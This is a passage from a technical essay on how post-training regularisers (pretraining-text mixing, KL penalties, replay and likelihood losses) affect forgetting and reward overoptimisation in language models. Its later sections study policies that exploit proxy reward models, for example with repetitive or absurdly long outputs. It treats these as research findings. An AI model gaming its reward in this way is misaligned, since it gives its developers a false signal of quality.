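$$L = L_{\text{DPO}} - \frac{\alpha}{|y_w|}\log \pi_\theta(y_w \mid x)$$

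Here $\alpha$ is the weight of the likelihood term and $|y_w|$ is the length of the response. DPO mainly increases the probability of the preferred response relative to the rejected one, which can happen even when both become less probable. The extra term keeps the preferred response's own probability high. Like the likelihood terms in the early summarisation systems, it uses curated answers and no text from outside the task.

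Developers may also have cared less about the benchmark scores that the mix was meant to protect. On the model-sharing site Hugging Face, BramVanroy asked whether anyone had tested InstructGPT's use of 10% pretraining text in supervised fine-tuning. A reply cited no public tests and suggested that the practice had become less important for chat models, which developers judged more by human evaluation than by academic benchmarks. This is one person's impression of the supervised stage, but the same reasoning would reduce interest in the mix during reinforcement learning.

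### Where the reports disagree

Researchers did not agree that reward training causes an alignment tax. The survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024) contrasts OpenAI's experience with Anthropic's. In 2022, Anthropic trained models with 13 million to 52 billion parameters on human preferences without mixing in pretraining text. The smaller models got worse on standard tests, but the 13B and 52B models improved on nearly all of them. Training on preferences also improved code models on HumanEval, a programming test.

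Model size could explain why Anthropic's result differs from that of Lin and colleagues, who found a clear alignment tax at 3B. It can't explain InstructGPT's result, because the 175B model trained without the pretraining mix lost many points. Anthropic and OpenAI used different base models, prompts and reward models, and any of these could have mattered. So could the choice of tests, especially if some penalise a conversational style of answer, as InstructGPT's zero-shot tests may have done.

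The reports also conflict on whether the KL penalty is enough. Qwen's team found it sufficient for reading comprehension, while OpenAI couldn't fully restore SQuADv2 and DROP even with a $\beta$ 100 times its usual value. Lin and colleagues' result falls between the two. The Qwen team tied its finding to one reward model, which could plausibly explain the difference. A reward model that favours accurate answers to varied questions puts less pressure on the policy to change the abilities these tests measure.

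The KL penalty may also have applied to a wider range of abilities in Qwen's runs. To train its reward model, the Qwen team classified user prompts with about 6,600 tags and sampled them for diversity, and its reinforcement learning prompts may have been similarly varied.

Lin and colleagues did not test code or mathematics, where mixing in pretraining text may have been most useful. The Qwen team found that the KL penalty worked except on those two abilities, so it still had a reason to use pretraining text for them. Lin and colleagues' results make averaging the better default for someone without the original corpus, but they leave open whether averaging would have preserved coding and mathematical ability.

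## Reasoning models and forgetting, 2025 and 2026

In 2023, the Qwen team still wanted pretraining text for two abilities, coding and mathematics. By 2025, both had become central subjects of reinforcement learning. Developers were training *reasoning models*, which reason at length in writing before they answer, and increasingly used *verifiable rewards*. A program computes these rewards by running unit tests on the model's code or comparing its final answer with a known one. The reward is often 1 for a correct response and 0 for a wrong one.

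This weakened one argument for the KL penalty. Stiennon and colleagues had used the penalty partly to keep the policy's responses close to those they had trained the reward model on. An answer check doesn't depend on such training data, so it works the same way however far the policy has moved. Policies can still exploit answer checks, but for other reasons. Researchers also began to test directly whether the penalty protects old abilities, its other supposed benefit.

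### Recipes without a frozen reference model

The Chinese company Moonshot AI trained Kimi K2, an open-weight model of 2025 with about a trillion parameters, on mathematics, logic puzzles, programming problems and software tasks taken from GitHub. For each problem $x$, the previous policy $\pi_{\text{old}}$ wrote $K$ responses, and training minimised

$$L_{\text{RL}} = \mathbb{E}_x\left[\frac{1}{K}\sum_{j=1}^{K}\left(r(x, y_j) - \bar{r}(x) - \tau \log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_j \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(y_j \mid x)}\right)^2\right]$$

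where $\bar{r}(x)$ is the average reward of the $K$ responses. The squared error for a response is zero when the logarithm equals $(r - \bar{r})/\tau$. If half the responses are correct and $\tau$ is 1, training therefore aims to make each correct response $e^{0.5}$, or 1.65, times as probable as before. A larger $\tau$ means a smaller step.

The formula has no frozen reference model. Because $\pi_{\text{old}}$ is updated along with the policy, $\tau$ limits how far the policy moves in each step but not in total, much like PPO's clip. Moonshot's next model also measures its penalty from the previous policy. The *Kimi K2.5 Technical Report* (2026) gives the penalty at each token as $\tau$ times the squared log-ratio, and the squared log-ratio is twice the k2 estimate of the KL divergence. Training also ignores the gradient from any token whose log-ratio falls outside a set interval. Moonshot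 found this essential for stability on long tasks with many tool calls, partly because its training and inference software compute slightly different token probabilities.

Moonshot doesn't explain in its descriptions of these objectives why they lack a frozen reference. Saving compute is one plausible reason, since a KL penalty requires a second model to process every response.

Other developers have kept the penalty but simplified it. According to Lambert, the public training code open-instruct now uses a fixed $\beta$ of 0.05, applied directly in the loss. Hugging Face's developers deleted the version of Ziegler and colleagues' adaptive controller in their training library, TRL, when they rewrote the code.

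### Forgetting and distance from the starting model

Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) found in *RL's Razor* that models trained by reinforcement learning without a KL penalty forgot surprisingly little, which suggests that the penalty is not the main protection against forgetting. They trained Qwen 2.5 3B-Instruct, a small instruction-tuned model, on one new task at a time: mathematics, chemistry questions or software tool use. For each task they trained dozens of models with different settings, some by supervised fine-tuning and some by GRPO with a reward of 0 or 1 and no KL penalty. They then measured the models' old abilities on six unrelated tests, including HellaSwag, TruthfulQA and the programming test HumanEval.

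With GRPO, accuracy on the new task rose while the old scores stayed almost level. Supervised fine-tuning reached similar accuracy only by losing much of the old performance, with the steepest drop in mathematics. A 7-billion-parameter robot-control model showed the same pattern when the team trained it to pick up a can and then tested it on opening and closing drawers.

To look for the cause, Shenfeld and colleagues built a much smaller experiment that they could repeat many times. They trained a three-layer network to label images of digits and clothing, then trained it further on the digits alone. In the second stage, any even digit counted as a correct label for an image of an even digit, and any odd digit for an image of an odd one, so many different policies could be perfectly accurate. They measured forgetting as the loss of accuracy on clothing.

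The team compared possible predictors of forgetting by fitting a quadratic curve to each. $R^2$ is the share of the variation in forgetting that the curve accounts for.

| Change from the starting network | $R^2$ |
|---|---|
| Forward KL on the new task | 0.96 |
| Reverse KL on the new task | 0.93 |
| Total variation distance on the new task | 0.80 |
| Change in weights, scaled by the Fisher matrix | 0.58 |
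| Absolute change in weights | 0.34 |

In the language model experiments, forward KL gave an $R^2$ of 0.71. Forward KL is a natural measure of forgetting because it grows when a policy stops producing outputs that the reference model produced. However, its advantage over reverse KL is small and was observed in the digit network.

The team measured all these KL divergences on prompts from the new task, not on prompts that test the abilities the model might lose. A KL penalty uses the same kind of prompts. The result therefore suggests that restraining the policy on training prompts can protect abilities those prompts don't exercise, at least where KL divergence on the training prompts predicts forgetting.

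Shenfeld and colleagues argue that reinforcement learning forgets less because it tends to find accurate policies close to the starting one. Suppose a model answers a question in one of three ways. Answers A and B are correct, with probabilities 0.6 and 0.2, and answer C is wrong, with probability 0.2. Removing C and rescaling the other two gives A a probability of 0.75 and B a probability of 0.25. Of all the policies that always answer correctly, this one has the smallest reverse KL divergence from the starting policy.

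| Policy after training (A, B, C) | Accuracy | Reverse KL from the start |
|---|---|---|
| 0.75, 0.25, 0 | 100% | 0.22 |
| 1, 0, 0 | 100% | 0.51 |
| 0, 1, 0 | 100% | 1.61 |

The smallest possible distance is $\log(1/p_{\text{correct}})$, where $p_{\text{correct}}$ is the starting model's accuracy. It is 0.22 here, but 4.6 for a problem the model solves once in a hundred attempts. Supervised fine-tuning on a file where every answer is B would produce the last row, because the loss doesn't take into account which correct answer the model was already more likely to give.

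*RL's Razor* proves that, under certain conditions, policy gradient training with a reward of 0 or 1 ends at the accurate policy closest to the starting model. The KL-penalised objective approaches the same policy as $\beta$ shrinks to zero, because it raises the probability of every correct answer relative to wrong ones by the same factor, which grows without limit. With such a reward, leaving out the penalty may therefore make little difference to where training should end.

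The proof assumes that the available policies form a convex family, which is generally not true of neural networks. It also concerns reverse KL, whereas forward KL was the better predictor of forgetting. In the example above, forward KL is infinite for all three policies because each assigns zero probability to an answer that the starting model sometimes gives. Real training doesn't push probabilities all the way to zero, and the two directions of KL agree when changes are small, but the theorem still doesn't quite explain the measurement.

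Two further experiments provide more direct support. In one, supervised fine-tuning of the digit network on the labels that minimised KL caused even less forgetting than reinforcement learning. In the other, supervised fine-tuning on the outputs of a network trained by reinforcement learning matched that network's trade-off between learning and forgetting. The choice of training answers seems to have mattered more than the algorithm.

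### On-policy data or the KL penalty

Chen, Razin and colleagues (2026), in *Retaining by Doing*, compared GRPO with and without a KL penalty. They trained four Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 models, with 1 to 8 billion parameters, on instruction following (IFEval), general knowledge (MMLU) or Countdown, a puzzle about reaching a target number by arithmetic. After training on one task, they measured the average drop in performance on the other two tasks as well as on a mathematics test and two safety tests.

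The table gives results for the two larger models, in percentage points. A negative drop is an improvement. The supervised data consists of responses from a 70-billion-parameter Llama model, filtered to keep only the correct ones. REINFORCE is an older and simpler form of reinforcement learning.

| Model and task | Supervised: gain, drop | REINFORCE: gain, drop | GRPO: gain, drop |
|---|---|---|---|
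| Llama 8B, IFEval | 25.2, 27.8 | 17.8, 7.7 | 18.4, 3.4 |
| Llama 8B, MMLU | 11.1, 38.5 | 8.6, −0.1 | 14.6, −0.2 |
| Llama 8B, Countdown | 25.5, 36.4 | 7.5, −0.8 | 60.4, −0.5 |
| Qwen 7B, IFEval | 24.2, 5.6 | 5.7, 2.9 | 17.0, 0.2 |
| Qwen 7B, MMLU | 9.4, 14.6 | 6.4, −0.6 | 8.4, 0.2 |
| Qwen 7B, Countdown | 10.4, 29.2 | 11.9, −0.1 | 29.2, −0.3 |

In one case, supervised fine-tuning on Countdown reduced the Llama model's win rate on AlpacaEval, a test of general conversation, from 41.6% to 0.0%. With GRPO instead, the win rate was 42.0%.

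The GRPO runs in the table used a KL penalty with $\beta$ at 0.05. Setting $\beta$ to zero gave a similar trade-off between gain and drop except for Llama models trained on IFEval, which include the largest GRPO drop in the table. The penalty may matter mainly when there is a large drop to prevent, which was not the case in most of these runs.

Chen and colleagues attribute the low forgetting to on-policy data. They tested this by varying when the model produced its training answers. Supervised fine-tuning on the starting model's own correct answers still caused severe forgetting, but it caused little or none when the model wrote new answers at the start of each epoch. Shenfeld and colleagues had reached a similar conclusion by comparing four objectives on the chemistry task. The two on-policy objectives caused less forgetting, whether or not they also lowered the probability of wrong answers.

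The two groups disagree about how KL divergence relates to forgetting. Chen and colleagues found a correlation of only 0.52 between forgetting and forward KL across their models, methods and tasks. Their results for the smallest Qwen model are one example of this weak relationship.

| Qwen 1.5B, trained on | Method | Forward KL | Drop on other tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | Supervised, own answers | 3.0 | 14.0 |
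| MMLU | Supervised, Llama 70B's answers | 9.2 | 11.9 |
| MMLU | GRPO | 0.4 | 0.5 |
| Countdown | Supervised, own answers | 896.1 | 19.5 |
| Countdown | Supervised, Llama 70B's answers | 846.6 | 29.5 |
| Countdown | GRPO | 34.9 | 0.9 |

GRPO on Countdown produced more than ten times as much KL divergence as supervised training on the model's own MMLU answers, yet it caused far less forgetting. Comparing KL across tasks may be unfair, since longer responses have more tokens to add to the total. But even within each task, the supervised method with the higher KL forgot less. Each estimate comes from 100 examples, so some of this could be noise. On this evidence, KL divergence on the new task distinguishes GRPO from supervised fine-tuning quite reliably, but it shouldn't be treated as a general predictor of forgetting.

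Neither study tested the pretraining mix. Chen and colleagues suggest that a model's own data are safer to learn from than off-policy data such as internet text, but their off-policy data consisted of answers to a new task. Their suggestion may not apply to replayed pretraining text, which is also off-policy, because the model has already learned to predict text like it. The gradient from this text should therefore be small at first and then mostly oppose changes that make the model worse at predicting it.

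### Why InstructGPT forgot more

InstructGPT was trained on-policy with a KL penalty, yet without pretraining text mixed in, it lost almost 18 points on SQuADv2 and 13 on translation. These results seem to contradict the newer studies, though there are several possible explanations.

Shorter training seems unlikely to explain why the newer experiments found smaller losses. Chen and colleagues' IFEval runs used 13,000 prompts, with five responses to each in both of two epochs. That makes about 130,000 responses, compared with 256,000 for InstructGPT. The average loss on other tasks in Chen and colleagues' runs was between 0.2 and 3.4 points, depending on the model. Doubling the number of responses would probably not increase losses of that size to 18 points, although learning rates and batch sizes also differed.

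Forgetting could also depend on how far training moves the model from its starting point. In a simulation with simple probability distributions, Chen and colleagues found that reinforcement learning began to cause forgetting when the new task was far from anything the policy already did. Turning GPT-3 into an assistant was arguably a larger change than teaching an existing assistant to solve Countdown. But InstructGPT's reinforcement learning also started from a model that had already been trained on human answers, and most of the loss in few-shot performance appeared after that training, so distance can't be the whole explanation.

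The choice of tests probably explains part of the difference. On HellaSwag, one of the few tests that both OpenAI and Shenfeld and colleagues used, InstructGPT's PPO model scored only about 3 points below GPT-3. Its large losses were in translation and in reading comprehension scored by word overlap. Neither of the newer studies reports such tests for its language models, so a reasoning model could have become worse at translating French without these results showing it.

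The form of the reward may be the most important difference. A reward of 0 or 1 treats all correct answers as equally good, so the policy can keep giving whichever ones it was already most likely to give. In GRPO, a group of responses that are all correct produces no reward gradient. A reward model nearly always scores one good response higher than another. With InstructGPT's $\beta$ of 0.02, a lead of 0.1 points multiplies a response's odds over the other by $e^{5}$, or about 148, in the policy that maximises the penalised reward. The reward therefore keeps pushing the policy to change long after its responses have become acceptable.

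Lin and colleagues' rejection sampling runs help to separate the effect of the reward from that of on-policy data. Their model trained on its own fresh answers in every round, much like the models that avoided forgetting in Chen and colleagues' experiments. But a reward model chose the answers, and translation and reading comprehension kept getting worse, so on-policy data alone evidently did not prevent forgetting. The experiments also used different base models and tests, so the reward may not explain the different results. A cleaner experiment would train one model twice on the same prompts, once with a learned reward and once with a verifiable one, and include translation among the tests.

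If the form of the reward is the main cause, the newer results apply only partly to large commercial models, because developers don't train them on verifiable rewards alone. For open-ended requests, Kimi K2 ranked its own responses against written criteria, and the *Kimi K2.5 Technical Report* describes separate models that grade responses for helpfulness, level of detail and visual quality. Such graders put the same continuing pressure on the model being trained as InstructGPT's reward model did.

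### Forgetting inside the training distribution

A policy can also lose the ability to solve problems of exactly the kind on which it is training. Qin, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Solve, Forgetting to Retain*, call the coming and going of solved problems *correct-set turnover*. They say that a policy has mastered a problem at step $t$ if all its sampled responses are correct. If $M_t$ is the set of mastered problems, then

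$$\text{retention}_t = \frac{|M_t \cap M_{t+\Delta}|}{|M_t|}$$

is the share that it still masters $\Delta$ steps later.

Qin and colleagues used GRPO to train Qwen3-VL-8B-Instruct, which handles both images and text, on reasoning problems. Validation accuracy levelled off after about 100 steps, but the number of problems the model had once solved and now got wrong kept rising, reaching about 190 of the roughly 500 it had ever solved.

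The cause is similar to that of InstructGPT's alignment tax. When the model solves a problem in every sampled response, all the responses get the same reward, so the problem produces no gradient. Training on other problems keeps changing the shared weights, and the policy can drift away from the solution. No term in the objective corrects this drift until some responses to the problem fail.

Random variation also accounts for some of the apparent turnover. When Qin and colleagues gave the policy mastered problems again, 269 of 1,275 reviews, or 21%, contained both correct and incorrect responses. A policy that always has a 97% chance of solving a problem will make at least one error in eight responses with probability $1 - 0.97^8$, or 22%. If each review used eight responses, the usual number in these runs, the 21% figure could in principle arise without any forgetting. The count of problems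 once solved and now wrong has the same weakness, because a problem that the policy solves only some of the time can enter the count after one lucky success.

A controlled comparison is more convincing because chance errors would affect immediate and delayed training equally. Starting from one checkpoint, the team trained the policy on the same mastered problems either immediately or after a delay of 5, 10, 20 or 40 steps, then tested it with 16 responses per problem. Delayed training led to lower retention, and the gap grew with the delay.

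The team's remedy, ReMind, keeps a queue of mastered problems. A newly mastered problem joins the queue with 25% probability. Every fifth step, problems from the queue replace up to 10% of the batch, and the policy writes new responses to them. If all responses to a problem are correct, it leaves the queue. Otherwise it goes to the back for another review. About 2% of all training prompts are reviews, so the method adds little computation.

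| Training method | Average score on eight benchmarks |
|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 57.88 |
| GRPO | 60.25 |
| GRPO with randomly chosen mastered problems | 62.40 |
| GRPO with randomly chosen earlier problems | 62.92 |
| GRPO with ReMind | 64.06 |

ReMind reduced the number of problems the policy had once solved but now got wrong from about 190 to 155, without reducing the number it had ever solved. Three more runs with different random seeds averaged 64.18, with very little spread. The team reports no repeated runs for ordinary GRPO, so it is hard to judge the smaller gaps in the table. Randomly repeating earlier problems produced about 70% of the improvement, so most of the benefit apparently doesn't depend on the queue.

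ReMind is a form of replay that repeats the prompts and has the current policy answer them, so the training data remain on-policy. It uses no pretraining text or stored answers. The method can protect only abilities for which the developer has prompts and a reward. Protecting translation, for example, would require a scored translation task, whereas the pretraining mix needs only text.

### The PTX loss in Kimi K2

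Kimi K2 is an unusually clear example of a large recent model trained with an extra likelihood loss during reinforcement learning. Moonshot calls this a *PTX loss*, after the pretraining term in InstructGPT. Moonshot computes it on high-quality samples selected by hand, instead of the passages from GPT-3's pretraining data that InstructGPT used.

Moonshot doesn't specify whether these samples are documents or prompts with answers. Either way, the loss is computed on curated data rather than ordinary pretraining text. If they are prompts with answers, the method is closer to the likelihood terms in the early summarisation systems than to InstructGPT's pretraining mix, except that Moonshot wanted them to protect a wide range of abilities.

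Moonshot says the loss is meant to stop the model from forgetting valuable data while it trains on many kinds of task together, and to reduce overfitting to the limited set of tasks in reinforcement learning. It also says the loss substantially improved generalisation across domains, but its description of the loss doesn't include scores with and without it, its weight or the dataset size. The claim is plausible, but outsiders can't tell how large the gain was or whether random pretraining text would have worked as well.

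Curated data have an advantage over the replay data in Lin and colleagues' experiments, because a developer who selects samples by hand can include plenty of material, such as translation, that is rare in a random sample of web text. But this protects only what the developer thought to include, and repeating a small dataset many times can cause overfitting.

### Likelihood losses on correct answers and demonstrations

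Some methods use a likelihood loss on the model's own correct answers. This looks like a supervised term added for stability, but if the answers come from the current policy, it is already a form of reinforcement learning. One of the objectives that Shenfeld and colleagues compared, *1–0 Reinforce*, samples responses, keeps the correct ones and raises their log-probability. With a reward $r$ of 0 or 1, its average gradient for one prompt is

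$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta}\left[r(y)\,\nabla\log\pi_\theta(y)\right] = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta}\left[(r(y) - \bar{r})\,\nabla\log\pi_\theta(y)\right]$$

where $\bar{r}$ is the policy's average reward. The two sides are equal because $\nabla\log\pi_\theta$ averages to zero over the policy's own samples. The right-hand side is GRPO's gradient before it divides by the standard deviation, leaving aside the clip and the small size of real groups. On average, the two methods therefore push the policy in the same direction on each prompt, which helps to explain why they forgot by similar amounts in the chemistry experiment.

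Such a loss can't replace the pretraining mix. It adds no text from outside the task and doesn't pull the policy back toward answers it has stopped giving, since those answers almost never appear in its samples.

*Hybrid* methods add demonstrations, which are responses written by people or by other models. Lv, Zuo and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Unified View of Large Language Model Post-Training*, describe many of them with one objective:

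$$J_\mu(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta}\left[r(x, y)\right] - \mu\,\text{KL}(\pi_{\text{demo}} \,\|\, \pi_\theta)$$

Here $\pi_{\text{demo}}$ is the distribution of the demonstrations and $\mu$ is the weight of the second term. This term is the same forward KL as in the pretraining mix, with demonstrations in place of ordinary text. The gradient of the full loss is the sum of a reward gradient on the policy's own samples and a likelihood gradient on the demonstrations. Lv and colleagues conclude that the two terms can work together in one loss. As with any two loss terms, their gradients can still point in different directions on a particular batch.

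Hybrids mainly help a model learn something new. If a policy never solves a problem, all its responses earn zero reward and reinforcement learning has nothing to learn from, but a demonstration can show it a solution. Developers balance the supervised and reinforcement learning terms with a fixed weight, a schedule, a rule based on the policy's entropy or a learned parameter. Lv and colleagues' method, *Hybrid Post-Training*, switches between supervised and reinforcement learning according to how often the policy's responses are correct. A 7-billion-parameter mathematics model trained with this method scored 7 points higher than their strongest baseline on AIME 2024, a competition test with only 30 problems.

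Some hybrids, such as SRFT and LUFFY, also treat demonstrations as if they were samples in a reinforcement learning batch. In Lv and colleagues' formulas, the demonstration gradient for SRFT is

$$A\,\nabla\pi_\theta(y) = A\,\pi_\theta(y)\,\nabla\log\pi_\theta(y)$$

where $A$ is the advantage. Ordinary supervised learning has no factor of $\pi_\theta(y)$. If the policy gives part of a demonstration a probability of 0.001, this factor makes the push toward it a thousand times weaker than a likelihood loss with the same $A$ would. LUFFY adds a function that reshapes this weighting. Without such a correction, the method loses the main strength of forward KL, its strong pull on responses that the policy has almost stopped giving.

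The studies of forgetting suggest some caution about hybrids, because hybrids train on demonstrations from another model, the kind of data that caused the most forgetting in supervised fine-tuning. Simultaneous on-policy training might limit the forgetting, but gains on mathematics benchmarks don't show whether it does.

### What developers disclose

Some developers use replay in supervised fine-tuning rather than in reinforcement learning. *Jupiter-N Technical Report* (Drayson, 2026) describes training Nemotron 3 Super, NVIDIA's open model with 120 billion parameters, to learn Welsh, British customs and how to use a computer terminal. About 22% of the training samples were meant to preserve the original model's behaviour. They included responses from the unmodified model and some of the conversations on which NVIDIA had trained it. Applying a likelihood loss to the unmodified model's responses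 penalises forward KL from that model and doesn't require running a frozen copy during training.

The model kept the earlier abilities that Drayson tested. With reasoning switched on, its score on grade-school mathematics went from 93.6% to 94.0%, and its score on IFEval, which tests instruction following, stayed at 90.2%. The main results don't include a version without replay, so they don't show how much of this was due to replay. Nemotron's developers had published its training data, so others could replay it. In 2023, most users of open models couldn't replay the original data because it hadn't been published.

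A published reinforcement learning objective is a poor guide to the full training recipe. Moonshot's formula for Kimi K2 leaves out the PTX loss, which appears only in a separate paragraph. The reinforcement learning section of the *Kimi K2.5 Technical Report* doesn't mention the loss in its formula or text. Moonshot may have dropped the loss or kept it without describing it again.

Outsiders have even less evidence about closed models. A finished model's weights don't show which losses were used to train it, and benchmark scores can't be used to isolate the effect of one loss term when data and methods have also changed. Researchers had the same difficulty with text-davinci-003. If a closed laboratory hasn't published its training objective, including any auxiliary losses, outsiders can't infer from this whether it still mixes pretraining text into reinforcement learning.

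## What the mix does to reward exploitation: evidence from 2022 to 2026

InstructGPT's developers never measured how the pretraining mix affected reward exploitation. A regulariser, meaning any added term that restrains training, could reduce exploitation in three different ways:

- It can slow training, so that the run ends before the policy has found an exploit or used it widely. Stopping earlier would do the same.
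- It can keep the text fluent, which rules out exploits made of gibberish.
- It can make an exploit less attractive than honest work, so that the policy becomes better than it would have been at any point in an unrestrained run.

Ziegler and colleagues' "easily easily easily" experiment showed the effect on fluency. The fall in InstructGPT's held-out reward as $\gamma$ rose could mean only that the mix slowed training. Researchers need to track true quality as well as measured reward to find out whether a regulariser does more than slow training.

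### True reward as the policy moves away

Human judgements are too expensive to collect in the numbers this requires. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton therefore replaced people with a "gold" reward model, the 6-billion-parameter one from InstructGPT. It labelled 100,000 pairs of responses, and they used 90,000 of these to train proxy reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters. They then trained a 1.2-billion-parameter policy with PPO against a proxy and tracked its scores from both the proxy and the gold model.

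The proxy score kept rising, while the gold score rose and then fell. Let $d = \sqrt{\text{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{init}})}$, where $\pi_{\text{init}}$ is the policy before reinforcement learning. The gold score, counted from zero at the start, fitted

$$R_{\text{gold}}(d) = d\,(m - b \log d)$$

where $m$ and $b$ are fitted constants. Setting the derivative to zero puts the peak at $d = e^{m/b - 1}$. The gold score is back at its starting level when $d$ is $e$ times as large, which means a KL divergence about 7.4 times that at the peak. Larger proxy models had a smaller $b$ and nearly the same $m$, so the peak was higher and came later.

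Gao and colleagues attribute the fall in the gold score mainly to responses unlike those in the proxy's training data. For example, a proxy may have learned from normal answers that longer is better, and then give high scores to absurdly long ones. Ordinary noise in the reward can't explain the fall. If the proxy equals the gold score plus independent, normally distributed noise with the same variance as the gold score, then on average half of any gain in the proxy is a gain in the gold score, which keeps rising.

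Nearly all their runs had no KL penalty. In the one experiment that varied it, the gold score depended only on how far the policy had moved from its starting point. A stronger penalty made the policy settle closer to that point, so its effect on the gold score was like that of early stopping. The penalty also raised the proxy score at a given distance, which widened the gap between the two scores. The team warned that this result could be particularly sensitive to hyperparameters.

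The experiments used InstructGPT's prompts and general setup, but the paper's text doesn't mention a pretraining loss, and none of its comparisons varies one. The same method could be used to test the pretraining mix, but these experiments don't show what the mix does.

### Overoptimisation without a reward model

Direct preference optimisation (DPO), which learns from comparisons without a separate reward model, starts from the policy that maximises the reward minus a KL penalty, $\pi^{*} \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}\exp(r/\beta)$, and solves that formula for the reward:

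$$r(x, y) = \beta \log\frac{\pi^{*}(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x)$$

Any policy therefore implies a reward function. The reward model's loss depends only on the difference between the scores of two responses to the same prompt, so $Z(x)$ cancels. Putting the implied reward into that loss gives

$$L_{\text{DPO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}\left[\log\sigma\left(\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w \mid x)} - \beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_l \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l \mid x)}\right)\right]$$

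where $y_w$ is again the preferred response and $y_l$ the rejected one. Training needs no samples from the policy, only the file of comparisons.

DPO has a KL penalty built into its derivation, but it overoptimises too. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) used GPT-4's judgements to measure true quality and found that the same formula in $d$ fitted DPO and similar methods, with half the error of a quadratic fit. Correcting for response length changed the trade-off but didn't remove the overoptimisation. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) still cited both results as evidence that true quality rises and then falls, and noted that Gao and colleagues had found no explicit law for the effect of the number of comparisons.

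A small example shows how DPO can go wrong. Suppose there are three possible responses with true rewards of 1, 0.5 and 0, and the only data is one comparison in which the first beat the second.

| Policy | First response | Second response | Third response | True reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.10 | 0.675 |
| One minimum of the DPO loss | 0.50 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
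| Minimum with a likelihood term added | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Once the policy gives the dispreferred response zero probability, the DPO loss is at its minimum, however the policy divides its probability between the preferred response and a third that was never compared. If the third response is bad, the policy can end up worse than the reference model by favoring it. Adding $-\log\pi_\theta$ of the preferred response to the loss prevents this by penalizing low probability on that response.

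### A likelihood loss from a worst-case reward

The example comes from Liu, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *Provably Mitigating Overoptimization in RLHF*, who argue that the likelihood term is more than a convenient patch. They derive it from the idea that a policy should do well even if the reward model is wrong in the most damaging way that the data allow. Let $y_0$ be a response from a baseline policy $\pi_{\text{base}}$ to the same prompt $x$. Their objective is

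$$\max_{\pi}\,\min_{r}\left\{\eta\,\mathbb{E}\left[r(x, y) - r(x, y_0) - \beta\,\text{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}})\right] + L_{\text{RM}}(r)\right\}$$

where $y$ comes from the policy and $L_{\text{RM}}(r)$ measures how badly a reward function explains the human comparisons. The likelihood loss follows in four steps:

1. For each policy, choose the reward function that makes the policy look worst relative to the baseline while still explaining the comparisons reasonably well. The weight $\eta$ sets how much pessimism counts against fit. If no comparison says anything about a response, its worst-case reward can be very low, so the policy gains nothing by betting on it.
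2. Swap the order of the maximum and the minimum. This is valid if the set of reward functions meets certain regularity conditions, for example if it is compact and convex.
3. For a fixed reward function, the best policy is now the familiar $\pi_r \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}\exp(r/\beta)$, and the KL-penalised reward it earns is $\beta\log Z_r(x)$. The expression inside the expectation becomes $\beta\log Z_r(x) - r(x, y_0)$.
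4. Replace the reward by the one that $\pi_r$ implies, as in DPO. The terms in $Z_r$ cancel and leave $-\beta\log\pi_r(y_0 \mid x)$ plus a constant, while $L_{\text{RM}}$ turns into the DPO loss.

The result is

$$L = L_{\text{DPO}} - \eta\beta\,\mathbb{E}\left[\log\pi_\theta(y_0 \mid x)\right]$$

So being pessimistic about the policy's responses relative to the baseline's is equivalent to imitating the baseline. Liu and colleagues also observe that $\beta$ only changes the size of DPO's update for each comparison, whereas the new term changes the update's direction.

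Their guarantee depends on *coverage*. The learned policy performs nearly as well as any target policy whose responses the comparison data cover well enough. The data must also cover the baseline's responses, because the theory relies on estimating the difference in reward between target and baseline from the data. The data needn't cover bad responses, which is the practical advantage. In their experiments, Liu and colleagues used the dataset's preferred responses as the baseline, which most directly ensures that the data cover it.

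The theorem guarantees that the method works with enough data, but not with the amount that developers have. The bound on the remaining gap in true reward shrinks with the square root of the number of comparisons, but it contains the factor $(1 + e^R)^2$, where $R$ is the largest possible reward. With rewards between 0 and 5 and 60,000 comparisons, the bound is above 50, although the gap can't exceed 5.

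For the experiments, the team repeated the training of two 7-billion-parameter Zephyr models with and without the likelihood term.

| GPT-4's judgement | DPO | DPO with likelihood term |
|---|---|---|
| First model, head-to-head on 150 prompts | 44.0% | 56.0% |
| Second model, head-to-head on 150 prompts | 46.0% | 54.0% |
| First model, AlpacaEval 2.0 corrected for length | 21.15% | 23.28% |
| Second model, AlpacaEval 2.0 corrected for length | 15.36% | 15.51% |

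All the differences favour the likelihood term, but a win rate on 150 prompts has a standard error of about four points, so none of them is convincing alone. Liu and colleagues also report that the preferred responses kept a higher probability during training, which they take as a sign of less overoptimisation. This is weak evidence, because the added term trains the policy to keep that probability high. In theory the term makes exploits less attractive, but the experiments don't measure how quality changes with distance, so they can't separate this effect from slower training.

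### Whether the argument covers pretraining text

It would be convenient if the same proof justified InstructGPT's pretraining term, which is also a likelihood loss. It doesn't, for three reasons.

The first is the prompt. In step 4, the terms in $Z_r(x)$ cancel because the policy's response and the baseline's response answer the same prompt, but a passage from a web page doesn't answer a customer's request. Someone could treat each passage as a response to an empty prompt, but then the pessimism would apply to what the policy writes after an empty prompt, and its answers to customers would have no baseline.

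Coverage also fails, because InstructGPT's contractors compared model responses with one another and never with web pages. Their judgements therefore don't necessarily indicate how the reward of a good answer compares with that of a random passage.

Finally, in the derivation, the reward function and the policy are chosen together, so the reward function can become more pessimistic wherever the policy would otherwise exploit it. InstructGPT's reward model was frozen during PPO, and a likelihood loss combined with a frozen reward doesn't reduce to the same formula.

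The proof is a better fit for likelihood losses on good answers to the training prompts, such as the human-written summaries that Paulus and colleagues mixed in, although their ROUGE reward was also fixed. Kimi K2's PTX loss might come close to fitting if its hand-picked samples are answers to similar prompts. Ordinary pretraining text can restrain an exploit only through shared weights, which the theorem does not cover.

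### Rare responses with enormous rewards

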